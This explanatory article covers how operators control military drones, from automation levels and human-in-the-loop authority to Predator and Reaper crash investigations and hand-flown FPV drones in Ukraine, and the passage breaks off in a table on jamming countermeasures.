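# How soldiers control unmanned military vehicles: control methods, levels of automation and authority

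## Basic terms: control modes, levels of automation and authority

Unmanned vehicles are aircraft, ground vehicles and boats with no person aboard. A soldier can control them remotely, or their own software can, and most military ones combine the two. Armed forces use them heavily for reconnaissance and increasingly for combat and support. The word "unmanned" describes only the vehicle. *Two Chapters of Technical Report* (Draper, Reising and Taylor, 2006), which introduces and summarizes the work of a NATO task group, starts from the position that no system is truly uninhabited, because an operator is always involved somewhere.

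How much the operator does varies. One soldier flies every turn with a stick, while another marks points on a map, selects a named task or types what the vehicle should achieve. Each of these ways of giving a vehicle commands is called a control mode. A ground robot, or unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), drives on land. "Off-board system" is a wider term for any vehicle, sensor or weapon that works away from the person or platform it serves. For a tank's crew, a drone scouting ahead and a microphone left beside a road are both off-board systems, but the camera on the tank's turret is not.

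Suppose an infantry battalion sends a reconnaissance drone to watch a road twenty kilometres away. The drone has wings, an autopilot and a camera on a swivelling mount, and it can carry one small missile.

### Three loops, one inside another

Operating the drone means running several control loops, repeating cycles in which a person or machine measures the current state, compares it with the desired one and makes a correction. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes three nested loops. The innermost, motion control, keeps the drone stable in the air. The next, navigation, gets it to the road on time by a route that avoids no-fly zones and air defences. In the outermost, mission and payload management, someone decides what the camera should look at, what the picture means and whether to stay. A busy operator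 tends to neglect a separate, intermittent check on the vehicle's health, such as its fuel and engine temperature.

Because the loops are nested, a failure in an inner loop disrupts those outside it. If the drone stalls, it can no longer follow its route or film, whereas a poor choice of what to film does not affect its flight. The operator must therefore attend to motion control first, and flying by hand takes up most of their attention. Cummings and colleagues blame numerous crashes of the Predator, an American drone, on operators who were overloaded or attended to the wrong loop, though they do not discuss the individual cases.

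The common control modes differ in where they place the operator.

| Control mode | What the operator does with the drone | Loop the operator works in |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Watches the video and steers continuously | Motion control, with the two outer loops on top |
| Waypoint control | Marks points on a map; the autopilot steers between them | Navigation, and the mission loop |
| Supervisory control | Sets a goal, watches the automation pursue it, steps in when needed | Mission, with visits to the inner loops |
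| Play calling | Calls a named, pre-defined task such as "watch this road" | Mission |

Signal delay puts a physical limit on teleoperation, in addition to the mental one. If a gust tips the drone and the signal takes a second to travel each way, the operator's correction arrives two seconds late or more. By then the drone has tipped further or righted itself, and the correction may make the problem worse. Draper and colleagues list this delay among the reasons why manual control of the inner loops may be impossible, in which case the remote operator must rely on automatic guidance.

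Supervisory control fits the table less neatly than the other rows because it describes a relationship between person and machine more than a device. The operator interacts with a computer from time to time, receiving feedback and sending commands. In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) adopt an existing list of five roles for the supervisor, usually performed in order. In the drone example, the operator would plan the watch on the road, instruct the software how to carry it out, monitor the flight, intervene when cloud hides the road, and learn from the result before planning the next sortie. Good planning and clear instruction reduce the need to intervene.

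Waypoints and plays are both ways of supervising in this sense, but a play delegates more in a single command. "Watch this road", for example, may cover the route, the circling height and the camera's movements, possibly for several vehicles. Even when an operator flies a drone with a stick, software usually smooths its flight. Cummings and colleagues considered every unmanned aircraft the US military owned in 2007 to be under supervisory control to some degree.

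### Ten levels between manual and automatic

A control mode describes where the operator works, but not how much of a decision the machine makes. For that, most of the literature uses a scale from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Later authors usually reprint a condensed version of the original table. The version below simplifies Chen and colleagues' wording and applies it to the decision of which vehicle on the road the drone should follow.

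| Level | What the computer does | The drone choosing a vehicle to follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator searches the video and picks one |
| 2 | Offers every alternative | Software lists all the vehicles in view |
| 3 | Narrows the choice to a few | Software lists three |
| 4 | Suggests one | Software highlights one truck |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The drone follows the truck once the operator presses "accept" |
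| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The drone follows the truck unless the operator presses "cancel" within ten seconds |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person as necessary | The drone follows the truck and reports the change |
| 8 | Informs the person only if asked | The operator must query the system to find out |
| 9 | Informs the person only if it "decides" to | Software filters what the operator hears |
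| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The drone follows what its program selects |

The step from level 5 to level 6 has attracted the most argument. Level 5 is management by consent, in which the machine proposes an action and carries it out only after the operator agrees. Level 6 is management by exception, in which the machine acts unless the operator stops it in time. Suppose a drone proposes to go after a truck while the operator is busy on the radio for twenty seconds. Under management by consent, the drone keeps to its old task and may lose the truck. Under management by exception, it goes after the truck, which may be the wrong one.

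Under management by consent, the operator must answer every proposal, and with several aircraft the proposals pile up. Management by exception removes that queue but introduces automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without checking it. Cummings and colleagues think management by exception can be effective for shutting down a nuclear reactor close to a dangerous state, where time is short and the risk high, but dangerous in military command, where the situation is uncertain and other people act with intent. The usefulness of a veto also depends on how much time and information the operator has. If the drone's operator has ten seconds to decide and two other aircraft to look after, level 6 works like level 7 in practice.

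Soldiers and lawyers more often speak of a human in, on or out of the loop. A person is in the loop when the machine cannot complete the function without a human act, which covers levels 1 to 5. A person is on the loop at level 6, where the machine can complete the function alone but the person watches it and can stop it. A person is out of the loop when they have no part in the decision, and Cummings and colleagues group levels 7 to 10 together on that ground. These terms are used loosely. When Draper and colleagues write that operators will always be "in the loop in some fashion", they mean involvement anywhere in the system. A drone firing at level 7 would meet that description if a person had chosen its patrol area. The phrase therefore needs to specify which function the person is in the loop for.

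### A separate level for each function

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The ten steps above apply to selecting decisions, so people mostly describe the automation of sensing and analysis as high, moderate or low.

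Take the drone on a day when it carries its missile. Its designers have automated navigation almost completely and weapon release not at all.

| Function | Navigating to the road | Releasing the missile |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Satellite receiver and sensors fix the position | The operator searches the video |
| Analysing it | Software compares position, wind and fuel with the plan | The operator works out whether the truck is military |
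| Selecting an action | Software picks a detour round a storm and reports it afterwards (level 7) | People decide, with no advice from software (level 1) |
| Carrying it out | The autopilot flies the detour | The operator presses the release |

A yes-or-no answer to whether this drone is autonomous would be uninformative, because its level of automation differs across the four rows. The average would be 4, but no function aboard operates at that level. Rating each row separately also makes it possible to see changes that a single number would obscure. If an engineer adds software that draws a box around every truck and labels some "hostile", the release button works as before and a human still presses it, but the analysis behind the shot is now partly automated.

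*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment in which participants in a simulated battle had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. Some received only information, which consisted of possible pairings and their distances. Others received advice in the form of a ranked list of all options, the top three, or the single best choice. The advice was correct 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in another. When it was correct, advice improved accuracy more than information did, and it sped up decisions. When it was wrong, accuracy dropped sharply with all three forms of advice, but not among participants who had only the information. The drop was larger with the 80 per cent system, presumably because its errors were too rare to put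 participants on guard.

The simulation contained no unmanned vehicles, so it is evidence about advice under pressure and only indirect evidence about drones. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude from it and an earlier air-defence study that designers can automate sensing and analysis heavily, but should keep the automation of decisions about lethal force at a moderate level unless the software is perfectly reliable. Their example of a fielded system with uneven levels is THAAD, an American weapon for intercepting ballistic missiles. Its automation is relatively high in the first three functions and low in action, so a person controls the launch. THAAD fits their rule awkwardly, because human control of the launch protects the last function, while the errors in the experiment arose one step earlier, in the decision.

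### The case against levels

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wanted to drop the vocabulary of "levels of autonomy" altogether. It had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies on these levels and found them of little help to designers, even counter-productive. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), argues that such levels focus attention on the computer instead of on how the computer and operator work together. It adds that they wrongly imply that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps and that a vehicle can stay on one of them for a whole mission.

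The imaginary drone shows why that last assumption fails. On a single sortie it takes off automatically, circles on autopilot while the operator points the camera by hand, and then loses its radio connection and flies home by itself. While circling, it operates at several levels at once, and the mixture changes with each phase. The board was more critical of how the levels affected spending and staffing. Programmes had turned the levels into roadmaps, with each step up as a milestone. Engineers built the function the next step required and neglected the displays that let an operator see what the software was doing. The resulting designs were brittle, and the services used extra people to make up for their shortcomings.

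The Defense Science Board proposed that, instead of using levels of automation, designers state who does what at each echelon (vehicle operator, section leader, mission commander) and in each mission phase, and what trade-offs each choice involves. For example, a route that is optimal for the expected weather may be hard to adjust when the weather changes.

The objection is convincing against roadmaps but weaker against the 1978 scale. The board more or less concedes this, since it describes Sheridan's scheme as a vocabulary for the state of interaction at a given moment, which others had misread. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* also says the original report was never meant to guide design. That defence does not apply to the 2000 model, which Parasuraman and colleagues offered as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. The model does answer the complaint about one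 level per vehicle, because it gives separate functions separate levels. It is less certain whether it predicts what operators do. In a reply to a fellow researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of this family may not describe behaviour in complex systems.

Shneiderman (2020) also objects that a single scale from human to machine control implies that more automation must mean less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and argues for high levels of both. The drone's autopilot is a fair example because it holds a steady circle, which gives the operator better control of the camera than flying by hand would.

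Levels of automation are still useful for describing systems, provided each level is given for a specific function at a specific moment. Cummings and colleagues used a shortened scale to compare nine studies of people handling several vehicles or aircraft at once, rating each control loop separately. All nine studies had fully automated motion control, and none discussed this, though it affects any estimate of fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can handle. The ratings were approximate and were assigned afterwards to experiments designed for other purposes. Without them, though, a trial in which the operator only approves targets looks comparable to one in which the operator also plots the routes. Researchers on car automation still use levels in this way. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) treats each level as a design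 variant with its own set of actions open to the machine.

### Ability, authority, responsibility and accountability

None of these scales shows who is in charge, partly because "control" covers four things. Ability is having the means to change what happens, namely a working link, the right switch, enough information and enough time. Authority is the recognised right to make a decision or take control. Responsibility is the duty to see that a task is done properly. Accountability is the obligation of a person or body to answer for the outcome.

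Suppose the drone's operator sees a truck that may be carrying rockets. She has the ability to fire because her controls include the weapon release. The battalion commander has the authority to order the strike. Her responsibilities include reporting accurately what the camera shows. If the truck is hit and turns out to have been full of farm workers, an inquiry may hold her, the commander or the army itself accountable.

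Authority over a drone and the ability to control it do not always go together. When the link fails, the commander still has full authority over the drone but cannot exercise it. A technician at an unlocked control station can control the drone but has no authority to do so. Automation can create a different mismatch, between responsibility and workload. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described operators in workplaces generally who had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

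Writers on automation also use "responsibility" in two senses. Draper and colleagues foresee giving software responsibility for supervisory tasks, though not necessarily authority. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo insist that humans always keep ultimate responsibility for outcomes. The two positions are compatible if software can be assigned a task but only people and institutions can be held accountable for it. The ten-level scale does not cover accountability. At level 6, the machine acts if the operator does not veto the action within ten seconds, but the scale gives no basis for deciding whether to blame the operator who missed the deadline, the commander who chose that setting or the designer who thought ten seconds was enough.

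Different people may hold different parts of the authority over a drone. Authority to steer covers the drone's path and perhaps its camera. A company commander on the ground may watch the video and ask for a closer look without having the right to move the aircraft. Authority to change the control mode is separate. The operator may be free to switch from waypoints to the stick, but software can also change the mode. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo discuss adaptive automation, which shifts the division of work during a mission in response to a critical event or to measurements of the operator's performance or bodily state. If the drone takes over navigation whenever its operator seems overloaded, whoever set the threshold for overload has exercised part of the authority to change modes in advance.

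Controlling the vehicle does not give a person authority to order force, which is also granted separately. Draper and colleagues want an aircraft to be able to complete its mission under jamming, within its rules of engagement (the orders that govern when troops may use force). Their sample rule allows force only if the human operator authorises it. Under that rule, if the link fails on the way to the road, the drone may keep steering itself or switch to its return-home mode, but it may not fire the missile.

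## Predator and Reaper control stations

Crews fly the American MQ-1 Predator drone and the larger MQ-9 Reaper from a cabin on the ground. The pilot and sensor operator sit side by side at nearly identical consoles. The pilot, normally on the left, has a stick, a throttle and several other levers, and watches video from the aircraft's nose. The sensor operator points the main camera. Either console works for either job, so the pilot can switch consoles if one fails.

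An autopilot can hold height, speed and heading, but the pilot can also fly by hand. The pilot then works in the innermost control loop, with less information than a cockpit provides. Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* reports that Brigadier General Guy Walsh, who commanded the Air Force wing at Kandahar, Afghanistan, compared the view to looking through a soda straw and disliked having to type commands on a keyboard.

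When the aircraft is far away, commands and video travel by satellite and arrive late. SatNews (2009) gives the delay as two seconds. Fox News' *Drone pilots confront country's enemies from Nevada desert* reports that a command takes 1.2 seconds to reach the drone, which is consistent with a round trip of about two seconds. But a Predator squadron commander quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor* put the delay at six seconds. A radio signal takes only about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down, so encoding, relaying and decoding must account for most of the rest.

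A two-second delay matters little while the autopilot circles at altitude, but an aircraft landing at 130 km/h covers about 70 metres in that time. The Air Force therefore divided each flight between two crews. A launch and recovery crew near the runway took off and landed over a direct radio link, and a mission crew in the United States flew the hours in between by satellite. McCann's *It takes a team to fly a Predator* quotes one of the launch and recovery pilots, who gave the delay as the reason for his job.

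This solution has a cost. Every flight now includes two handovers between stations, on top of any transfer between the consoles within one station.

### The crash near Nogales

On the night of 24 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection sent a Reaper, which its manufacturer, General Atomics, calls the Predator B, to patrol the Mexican border. The agency owned the aircraft, General Atomics supplied the pilots and technicians, and a Border Patrol agent ran the camera. The mission was civilian, but it ended in an accident that is the clearest public example of what can go wrong when a pilot changes consoles.

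The trouble centred on the condition lever. Its function depended on whether its console was being used to fly the aircraft or run the camera, according to *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents.

| Position of the condition lever | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console running the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
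| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris where it is |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind to reduce drag | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, so the checklist for a frozen console required the pilot to push the second console's lever forward before transferring control to it.

Problems began before take-off, when the left console would not connect to the aircraft. The station had almost no spare parts, so a technician swapped the main processor cards of the two consoles, and the connection then worked. Aviation Accident Summaries' *Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121* reproduces the board's narrative of the flight that followed.

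The accident pilot started his second shift at 3 a.m. Shortly afterwards, his lower screen went blank and came back with frozen data. The technician saw a warning that the left console had locked up and told him to switch to the right one. The pilot telephoned his former instructor, who was in a hangar across the ramp. The Border Patrol agent gave up the right-hand seat and left the cabin. The pilot then transferred control without using the checklist and, because he was in a hurry, without matching the levers on the two consoles. The right-hand lever was still in the middle, so the transfer closed the fuel valve and the engine stopped.

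The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The right console's main display was not showing engine data, because camera operators do not need it. An alarm sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant the loss of a satellite link, according to the extracts in SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*. The pilot told the technician that the second console had frozen too, although it was working.

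They switched off the ground transmitter to break the connection and put the aircraft into lost link, in which it was programmed to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set route until contact returned. With no engine it could not climb, so it glided along the route and sank behind the mountains, where the radio could not reach it. The instructor came in just after the transmitter went off and saw that the levers were in the wrong position, but by then the aircraft was too low to contact. It hit the ground at about 3.50 a.m. within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

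In this case, lost link removed the pilot's best chance of reopening the fuel valve, though it is a sensible response to a frozen console when the aircraft itself is working properly. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. A Coast Guard crew restarted the engine of a very similar aircraft in 2004, after a change of operating positions cut off its fuel.

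The aircraft also had a backup satellite link and an automatic ignition system, but neither worked once the engine stopped. The aircraft was then running on its battery and shut down equipment to save power. The satellite link was among the first systems to shut down, and the automatic ignition could not work without it. The transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and height to air traffic control, also shut down, so controllers lost track of the aircraft as it descended without power through unprotected airspace.

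### Blaming the pilot and blaming the lever

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor from the cabin. It listed repeated, unresolved console lock-ups, inadequate maintenance by the manufacturer and inadequate oversight by the border agency as contributing factors. The station's logbook recorded nine lock-ups in three months, including two on the day of the flight. The staff had come to treat them as routine and restart the console.

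The pilot was authorized to fly only if an instructor was physically present. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console has no condition lever, and 27 on the Predator B. He had not completed five items of his conversion training, including handovers on the ground and in the air. The border agency had no fully trained official to approve pilots, and a trainee in that post had given him the conditional approval verbally. With the instructor across the ramp, the pilot had no authority to fly, but he could still control the aircraft and nobody in the cabin stopped him.

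The NTSB did not mention the lever in its probable cause, but in its recommendation letter it warned that giving one lever two functions could lead to an unintended engine shutdown, and asked for modifications to prevent it. There was already a proposal to block transfers of control while the lever positions did not match, but neither the agency nor General Atomics had released the design details.

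In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology describe the error as mode confusion, in which a machine behaves unexpectedly because its user has overlooked the state it is in. They prefer a warning and a lockout to more training because they think designers should expect operators to make mistakes. They also criticise the backup systems and the confused system for approving pilots. They say their analysis uncovers causes that the NTSB left out. This is only partly fair, because the probable cause mentions neither the lever nor the failed restart, but the recommendation letter discusses both at some length.

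Ten years later, the Air Force lost a Predator in a similar way. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017), a software fault froze the pilot's console on 8 March 2016 during a combat support mission, and the crew lost the data link at the same moment. They switched to the second console, where the throttle was at idle. The link came back, but about five seconds later the crew stopped receiving data from the aircraft again. They assumed that the aircraft had also stopped receiving commands and was flying its emergency route. But it was still receiving commands from the second console, and with the throttle at idle and the autopilot holding airspeed, it descended into the ground.

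This time the investigator mainly blamed the equipment, because the station gave no clear sign that it was still transmitting and the throttle was at idle. He also faulted unclear checklists and the unscheduled presence of an instructor, which had added to the confusion. Having an instructor in the cabin therefore does not reliably make up for a station that does not clearly show its state.

A lockout for mismatched levers would probably have saved the aircraft at Nogales, but not the Reaper that crashed at Syracuse, New York, on 25 June 2020. The Syracuse pilot meant to move the flap lever but pulled the condition lever, which cut off the fuel. The Air Force's accident board found that the pilot's misidentification of the lever caused the crash and that the location and design of the two levers contributed. The Nogales crash involved the same control, but there the pilot's error was failing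 to move it before its function changed. Preventing a mix-up like the one at Syracuse calls for levers that differ in shape or position, or a guard that requires a separate movement before the fuel can be cut.

Handovers between stations have caused accidents too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Failure to Calibrate* reports that in November 2015 a Reaper with a failed generator diverted to an alternate landing crew, who took control without calibrating their station for that type of aircraft. The Reaper went into reverse thrust and stalled. *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018) describes another Reaper crash, in Nevada in June 2016, about two minutes after a mission crew took over. The aircraft was at 8,500 feet, and the new crew did not realise that their autopilot had a minimum of 9,000. When the aircraft began to climb,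 the pilot thought it was malfunctioning and used a quick command that switched off every autopilot mode, and with them the automatic stall protection. He then went back to the handover checklist and missed the stall warnings.

The investigators blamed the Nevada pilot for putting the checklist before flying the aircraft, whereas the Nogales pilot had ignored the checklist. Jaussi and Hoffmann add that a pilot on board can often feel and hear an approaching stall, while a remote pilot has only the displays and alarms.

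### Pilots, operators and automatic landing

If satellite delay makes it impractical to land an aircraft by hand from afar, software aboard the aircraft can land it instead. The Army used such software, while the Air Force kept landing its Predators by hand. The Air Force also used rated pilots, meaning officers with a formal pilot qualification, whereas the Army used soldiers it had trained specifically as drone operators.

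The Army's landing system worked with its small Shadow drone and with the Sky Warrior, a relative of the Predator later called the Gray Eagle. According to Route Fifty, a radar beside the runway tracked a transponder on the aircraft and measured its direction and elevation. Software compared this position with the correct descent path and sent commands for speed, pitch and roll. If a gust pushed the aircraft outside set limits, the software broke off the landing and brought it round for another attempt. A manager at AAI, which made the Shadow and so had an interest in defending it, counted more than 100,000 missions with the system. He remembered very few landing incidents that it had caused, but this was a recollection, not a measured accident rate.

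In 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's departing head of acquisition, criticised the Air Force for not budgeting for automatic landing. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him as saying that the service had lost a third of the Predators it had bought, and that a significant fraction of the losses came from the ground station or the way pilots used it. He expected automatic landing and other station improvements to cut losses by 25 per cent.

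His office reported that the Air Force had acquired 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 of them in serious accidents. Human error accounted for 36 per cent of those losses, and 15 per cent of the accidents happened during landing. A spokesman then said that many of the human-error cases were due to problems with the ground station. He had no comparable data for the Army.

These numbers limit what Young's argument can prove. Fifteen per cent of 65 is about ten, so a flawless landing system would have saved about ten Predators over fifteen years, but not the other 55 or so. A cut of 25 per cent would mean saving sixteen, at least six of them through other improvements to the station. That is plausible given Nogales, but it is a different argument from the one about landing. The spokesman's clarification also weakens any inference about pilots, because an accident that began with a confusing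 console is little evidence of whether the person using it should have been an officer or a trained soldier.

Comparisons with crewed aircraft need similar care. Jaussi and Hoffmann cite a loss rate of 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours in the five years to 2005, against 3.0 for the U-2 spy plane and 1.6 for the A-10 attack aircraft. By the end of that period, the Predator fleet had flown about 141,000 hours in total and the A-10 fleet more than four million. Accident rates generally fall as a fleet gains experience and engineers correct early faults, so the Predator's higher loss rate, though real, partly reflects how new the programme was.

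The share of accidents attributed to people varies even more. Jaussi and Hoffmann review four studies of Air Force drones, by Williams (2004), Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2006), Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), and Giese, Carr and Chahl (2013). The Army's own figures come from Koch (2021), in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, written for the Army's safety centre.

| Count | Events included | Share involving human error or human factors |
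|---|---|---|
| Williams | 15 serious Predator accidents, 1999–2003 | 67% |
| Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable | 42 Air Force accidents, mostly Predators, 1993–2003 | 79% |
| Tvaryanas and Thompson | 54 Predator accidents and 41 near misses, 1997–2005 | 51% (crew failures only) |
| Pentagon, 2009 | 65 Predators lost since 1994 | 36% |
| Giese, Carr and Chahl | 52 serious Predator and Reaper accidents, 2004–2012 | 42% |
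| Koch | Army Gray Eagle accidents, five years to 2021 | 41% |
| Koch | Army Shadow accidents, 2019–2021 | 40% |

Estimates of the share of Predator accidents involving human error range from 36 to 79 per cent, although several of the counts overlap in time. The estimates differ because they cover different events and use different definitions. Some include any human factor, such as bad procedures or poor supervision, and others include only errors by the crew. In the Giese study, the operator was the main cause in 59 per cent of the human-error cases, or about a quarter of all the accidents.

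The Army's share of about 40 per cent cannot show whether its operators did better or worse than the Air Force's pilots. It covers later years than the Pentagon's count of lost aircraft and includes less costly accidents, which that count left out. The share also doesn't measure how often accidents happen, so a fleet with very few mechanical failures could have a high proportion of human error and still be safe.

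Koch's figures show that human error persists in a fleet that lands itself. The human share of Shadow accidents rose from 17 per cent in 2016–2018 to 40 per cent in 2019–2021, while flying hours fell from about 77,000 in 2017 to about 31,000 in 2021. Most of his examples involve mistakes in preparation. One crew did not load terrain data into the station, and the aircraft flew into the ground. Another made mistakes with the lost-link settings and an antenna, and the aircraft ran out of fuel. A third launched in the wrong flight mode, and the aircraft pitched down straight after take-off. Automatic landing prevents manual landing errors, but crews can still get the settings wrong. Koch recommends closer supervision and strict use of checklists, as the NTSB first did after the Nogales crash.

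No published comparison settles whether trained operators are as safe as rated pilots, because the services also differed in landing method and aircraft, and the Army usually kept its crews in the theatre of operations. A fair test would compare landing accidents per thousand landings for aircraft of similar size in similar winds, with pilots and operators using the same system. The evidence for automatic landing is better, since it worked routinely in the Army and on the Air Force's large Global Hawk, but how much it affected total losses is uncertain.

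The Air Force eventually adopted automatic take-off and landing for the Reaper too. General Atomics demonstrated it over a satellite link with a newer version of the aircraft (GA-ASI, 2018). An Air Force test squadron showed in 2021 that a Reaper could operate without a local control station, and the next year crews moved one from Hawaii to Guam and Palau. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*, student crews later landed two Reapers by satellite in North Dakota, and all students at the main training unit now qualified on the method in a simulator. A Reaper crew practised satellite landings in Nevada in November 2024, as recorded in *11th ATKS SLR Touch and Go* (Nuzzi, 2024).

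The change moves the pilot from motion control to supervision during the part of the flight where delay does most harm. The autopilot corrects for gusts without waiting for commands by satellite, while the distant crew remains responsible for the safety of the flight. The change also removes the local launch crew and two handovers per flight. Engineers are also trying to reduce the delay itself. In December 2022 General Atomics and the Air National Guard flew a Reaper using low-orbit satellites for communication, and SatNews' *GA-ASI flight tests LEO SATCOM on MQ-9A* (2023) reports a significant reduction in delay but gives no figure.

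The Air Force made the change mainly for mobility. A Reaper detachment used to need about 55 maintainers plus a control station, but the exercises needed only ten people and a pallet and a half of equipment. The smaller detachment makes it easier to spread aircraft among small airfields that an enemy would struggle to target. None of these accounts compares accident rates before and after the change, so Young's claim about losses remains untested on the Reaper, which replaced the Predator.

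## Hand-flown attack drones in Ukraine

While the US Air Force was moving its Reaper pilots from manual flying to supervising the aircraft, Ukraine was training tens of thousands of drone operators, many of whom fly by hand. A common aircraft is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that usually carries an explosive charge into its target and is destroyed in the explosion.

Ukraine's defence ministry recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025 and credited drones with more than 80 per cent of the enemy targets destroyed, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, put their share of strikes above 95 per cent. These figures cover drones of every kind and come from a government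 that awards units points for each confirmed hit. They also exclude failed attempts, so they can't be used to calculate a hit rate.

### Flying through goggles

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone wears goggles that show live video from its forward-facing camera, and steers with two sticks. Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer, describes his six months with an FPV team in the Donbas in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. He explains that FPV drones began as racing toys, so their designers put agility ahead of stability. The drones cannot really hover or linger over a target, and the cheap military versions also lack a compass and satellite receiver.

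A navigator sits with the pilot, watches the FPV video alongside pictures from reconnaissance drones, and gives directions aloud. The pilot continuously controls the drone's motion and shares navigation with the navigator, while higher command usually requests the attack. Other people prepare and repair the aircraft. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, reprinted from The Economist, reports that even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it. This reverses the usual fan-out ratio, with several people to one vehicle.

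*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists signal delays of two to three seconds among the pilot's difficulties. That is at least as long as the Reaper's satellite delay. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel 40 to 60 metres in that time, so a pilot could not steer it between trees. The figure probably describes bad connections more than normal ones.

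Estimates of training time vary with the point at which training is considered complete. *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026) describes 51 days of basic military training, then five weeks at an army drone centre. The Azov Corps adds three or four weeks of its own. In Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*, instructors at another centre said the FPV course takes close to two months, compared with 39 days for the Mavic, a Chinese consumer drone that stabilises itself. An officer in a drone battalion added that an average pilot needs about three months of flying under a veteran before handling most missions alone. Most of the pilots Jajcay met had skipped the formal course and learned on the job. A trainer interviewed in C4ISRNET's *Of fiber optics and FPVs* (2025) reported a shortage of pilots and an even greater shortage of motivated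 recruits.

Reported success rates vary even more. Isegoria's *It really depends on how skillful the pilot is* reposts figures that appear to come from the same trainer. *Game of drones* (2025), from the Polish research institute OSW, gives a broader estimate.

| Source | Basis | Success rate without terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Jajcay, June 2025 | His own count of one team's sorties | 43% hit and detonated; 20–30% if requests the team had to decline count as failures |
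| CSIS, March 2025 | Interviews with front-line operators | 10–15% for most missions; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots |
| Isegoria, apparently late 2025 | One trainer's estimate | 70–80% for the best pilots; 40–50% for middling ones |
| OSW, October 2025 | Estimate for FPV strikes generally | 20–40% destroy the target |

Jajcay's figure is the only actual count, and it covers one team in one sector. The others are estimates by people who define success differently, since a drone can hit a tank without destroying it. Even a hit may add little. Most sorties by Jajcay's team were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already struck, and fewer than one in ten achieved something that only an FPV drone could have done.

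Analysts generally agree that a pilot's skill matters, but nobody has measured how much. Matlack and Gill repeat an estimate that the pilot accounts for up to 80 per cent of a mission's success. They describe this estimate as common among their interviewees but cite only one interviewee for it.

### Losing the signal near the target

Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 per cent of the sorties Jajcay counted. A jammer drowns out the radio signal between pilot and drone, and Russian units often place portable jammers beside valuable equipment. According to CSIS, these cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. Pilots therefore tend to lose control in the last seconds of an attack, when they must steer most precisely to aim.

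Terrain can have the same effect. The pilot may be ten kilometres away, and as the drone descends, hills and buildings come between them. Sometimes the pilot can only point the drone at the target and hope that momentum carries it there, which makes it hard to hit something as small as a doorway. About 3 per cent of all the team's sorties failed because of Ukrainian jammers it had not been warned about, and at least 3 per cent failed because of interference from other drones.

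OSW cites an estimate that jamming stopped up to 75 per cent of all drones used by both sides in 2024, which is much higher than Jajcay's figure. The two figures are not directly comparable. Jajcay's excludes flights his team refused because it expected jamming, while the 75 per cent is an upper limit for every type of drone on both sides.

### Cable, terminal guidance and assisted navigation

Ukraine and Russia have answered the problem in three main ways, which leave different parts of the flight to the person.

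| Control method | Flight to the area | Choice of target | Last few hundred metres | When the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary radio | Pilot | Pilot and navigator | Pilot | The drone usually crashes |
| Fibre-optic cable | Pilot | Pilot and navigator | Pilot | Jamming has no effect, but a broken cable ends control |
| Terminal guidance | Pilot | Pilot and navigator | Software | The attack continues |
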